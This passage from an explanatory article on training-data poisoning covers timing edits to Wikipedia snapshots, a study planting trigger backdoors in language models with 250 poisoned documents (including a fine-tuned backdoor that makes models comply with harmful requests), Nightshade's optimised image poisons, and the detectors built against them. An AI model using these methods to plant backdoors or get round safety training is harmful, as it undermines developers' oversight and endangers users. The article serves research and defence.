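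The other method uses Wikipedia, which appears in most text datasets. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but developers train on snapshots of the whole site, which Wikipedia takes twice a month in a predictable order. In tests on past records, which involved no edits to Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when the snapshot would reach a given article. An attacker who edits an article just before then gets the change into the snapshot even if a volunteer removes it soon afterwards. Carlini and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of English articles could be altered this way, assuming that Wikipedia did not block the attacker for making so many edits.

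Both gaps have partial remedies. Six of the image datasets now publish a cryptographic hash of each picture, a code that changes if the file changes at all. Developers can discard any download that does not match its hash. This fully blocks attacks that rely on buying expired domains, but it also discards harmless pictures, because websites often resize or re-encode them. Of the 2.9 million images in one 2018 dataset that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched the originals. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested taking snapshots in random order or holding each one back for a day so that volunteers can correct it. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that volunteers catch from 50% to 90%.

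### Language models and 250 hand-made documents

An attacker who can place a few hundred documents in a language model's training data may not need gradients. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each document was ordinary text followed by a fixed trigger and several hundred random tokens, meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

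The backdoor worked in models of every size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. The perplexity of its output rose by more than 200 after the trigger. A rise of 50 already indicates noticeably garbled text.

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish, a fairly harmless behaviour, because they could measure it without further training. In separate fine-tuning experiments, they planted a backdoor that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean data for Llama grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the safety training that commercial models later receive.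 In another experiment, in which the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

These results suggest that optimisation is often unnecessary where filtering is weak, since an attacker who expects no inspection has no reason to hide the trigger. But Souly and colleagues did not run any filters, and several hundred random tokens are the sort of text that developers discard. The quality classifier that caught all of Winter Soldier's garbled poisons would probably catch these too. A backdoor with a fluent response would be harder to detect.

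### Nightshade

The best-known optimised poison in public use was built to protect artists. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that alters pictures so that they damage image generators trained on them. Website owners can ask AI companies not to collect their pictures but can't enforce the request, and the program is meant to deter companies from ignoring it.

The attack targets the meaning of an ordinary word. After training on enough altered pictures of dogs, a model should draw something else, such as a cat, whenever a user asks for a dog. This is not a backdoor in the usual sense, because any user who types the word gets the wrong picture.

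Nightshade uses a version of feature collision. It first has an image generator draw typical cats. Then it takes a photograph x of a dog with an accurate caption and looks for a change δ that minimises

‖F(x + δ) − F(a)‖²,

where a is one of the generated cats and F gives the generator's internal features. A penalty applies if the change becomes too visible according to LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look to people. The result still looks like a dog and has a correct caption, but a model in training receives features close to those of a cat.

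#### Reported effect

Shan and colleagues trained one model from scratch on a million images and updated three existing ones, including Stable Diffusion XL, on 100,000 new images each. About 100 poisons were enough to corrupt a word in all four. With 50, a classifier failed to recognise the requested object or style in 70% to 80% of the generated pictures. The hand-made alternative, which pairs pictures of cats with captions about dogs, needed 500 to 1,000 poisons. Not all of this gain comes from the gradient, because Nightshade also selects captions that focus on the chosen word and uses very typical pictures of the replacement as targets.

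Nightshade transferred unusually well. With 200 poisons, it succeeded 87% to 96% of the time when the attacker used the victim's own model as the surrogate and 72% to 90% of the time with one of the others. The damage also spread to related words, so poisoning "dog" affected "puppy" and "husky". When Shan and colleagues poisoned 250 words at once in Stable Diffusion XL, with 100 poisons each (25,000 in total), the quality of its pictures fell sharply even for words they had not attacked.

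The figure of 100 poisons per word would probably not hold for a large model trained from scratch. In the model that Shan and colleagues trained, the number of poisons needed rose with the number of clean images related to the word, staying at about 2% of it. The existing models had learned each word from an average of 986,000 related images. If the same proportion held at that scale, an attacker would need about 20,000 poisons for one word. Souly and colleagues found no such growth for language backdoors, probably because clean text never contradicts the meaning of a secret trigger, whereas Nightshade has to override what a model learns about dogs from thousands of clean pictures.

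#### Detection and removal

The first filters tested did little to stop Nightshade. Shan and colleagues checked whether each picture matched its caption, using a threshold that also flagged 10% of clean data. The check caught 89% of the hand-made poisons but only 47% of Nightshade's. Removing the Nightshade poisons it caught lowered the attack's success by less than four percentage points, since about 159 of the 300 poisons for each word remained. A filter for high training loss did no better, and one for unusual gradients caught less than 32%. Replacing every caption with an automatic description hardly helped either. Because both kinds of poison had the same goal in the caption test, the result is fairly direct evidence that optimisation can help poisons get past a general filter.

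*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) trained a detector to recognise pictures poisoned by Nightshade. SAGE had depended on finding two confirmed poisons, but *LightShed* used Nightshade's public program to make as many as it needed. In its test, the detector recognised 99.98% of Nightshade's pictures and wrongly flagged none of the clean ones.

LightShed can also clean the pictures. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that it suppresses a picture's content to bring out the added pattern, estimates that pattern and subtracts it. A company that can do this has no need to leave the pictures out of its training data. This weakens Shan and colleagues' argument that Nightshade would still serve its purpose if companies learned to detect it, because they would then exclude the pictures.

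Nightshade's developers could change the program to evade the current detector, and Foerster and colleagues hope their results will lead to stronger protection. But people training a detector can download any public tool too. An attacker with a private method would not have this problem, so LightShed's near-perfect score is only weak evidence that detectors can catch optimised poisons in general.

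### Real-world cases

None of these studies documents an optimised poison that secretly changed a deployed commercial model. Researchers ran the AutoML attack as a test, and Shan and colleagues measured Nightshade's effects in models they had trained themselves. Nightshade, which makes such poisons, was downloaded 250,000 times in its first five days, and by 2025 it and Glaze, a related program that protects an artist's style, had been downloaded almost nine million times in total, according to the University of Cambridge. But downloads do not show how many altered pictures people have posted, how many of those ended up in training sets, or whether they affected any model.

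Carlini and colleagues looked for real attacks through expired domains. They searched two image datasets for websites whose owner and pictures had both changed. In the smaller dataset, with about three million images, the only match belonged to a domain trader who had replaced the pictures with advertisements. They also compared copies of LAION-400M from November 2021, April 2022 and August 2022 and found nothing malicious.

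That search is now more than four years old and covers only one way of getting data into a training set. It would have missed poisons that people uploaded to their own websites, as Nightshade's users do. For LAION-400M, Carlini and colleagues also had only numerical summaries of the original pictures' content, not the files themselves. They counted a picture as changed only if its summary had shifted noticeably, so they might have missed an optimised poison that alters each pixel very slightly.
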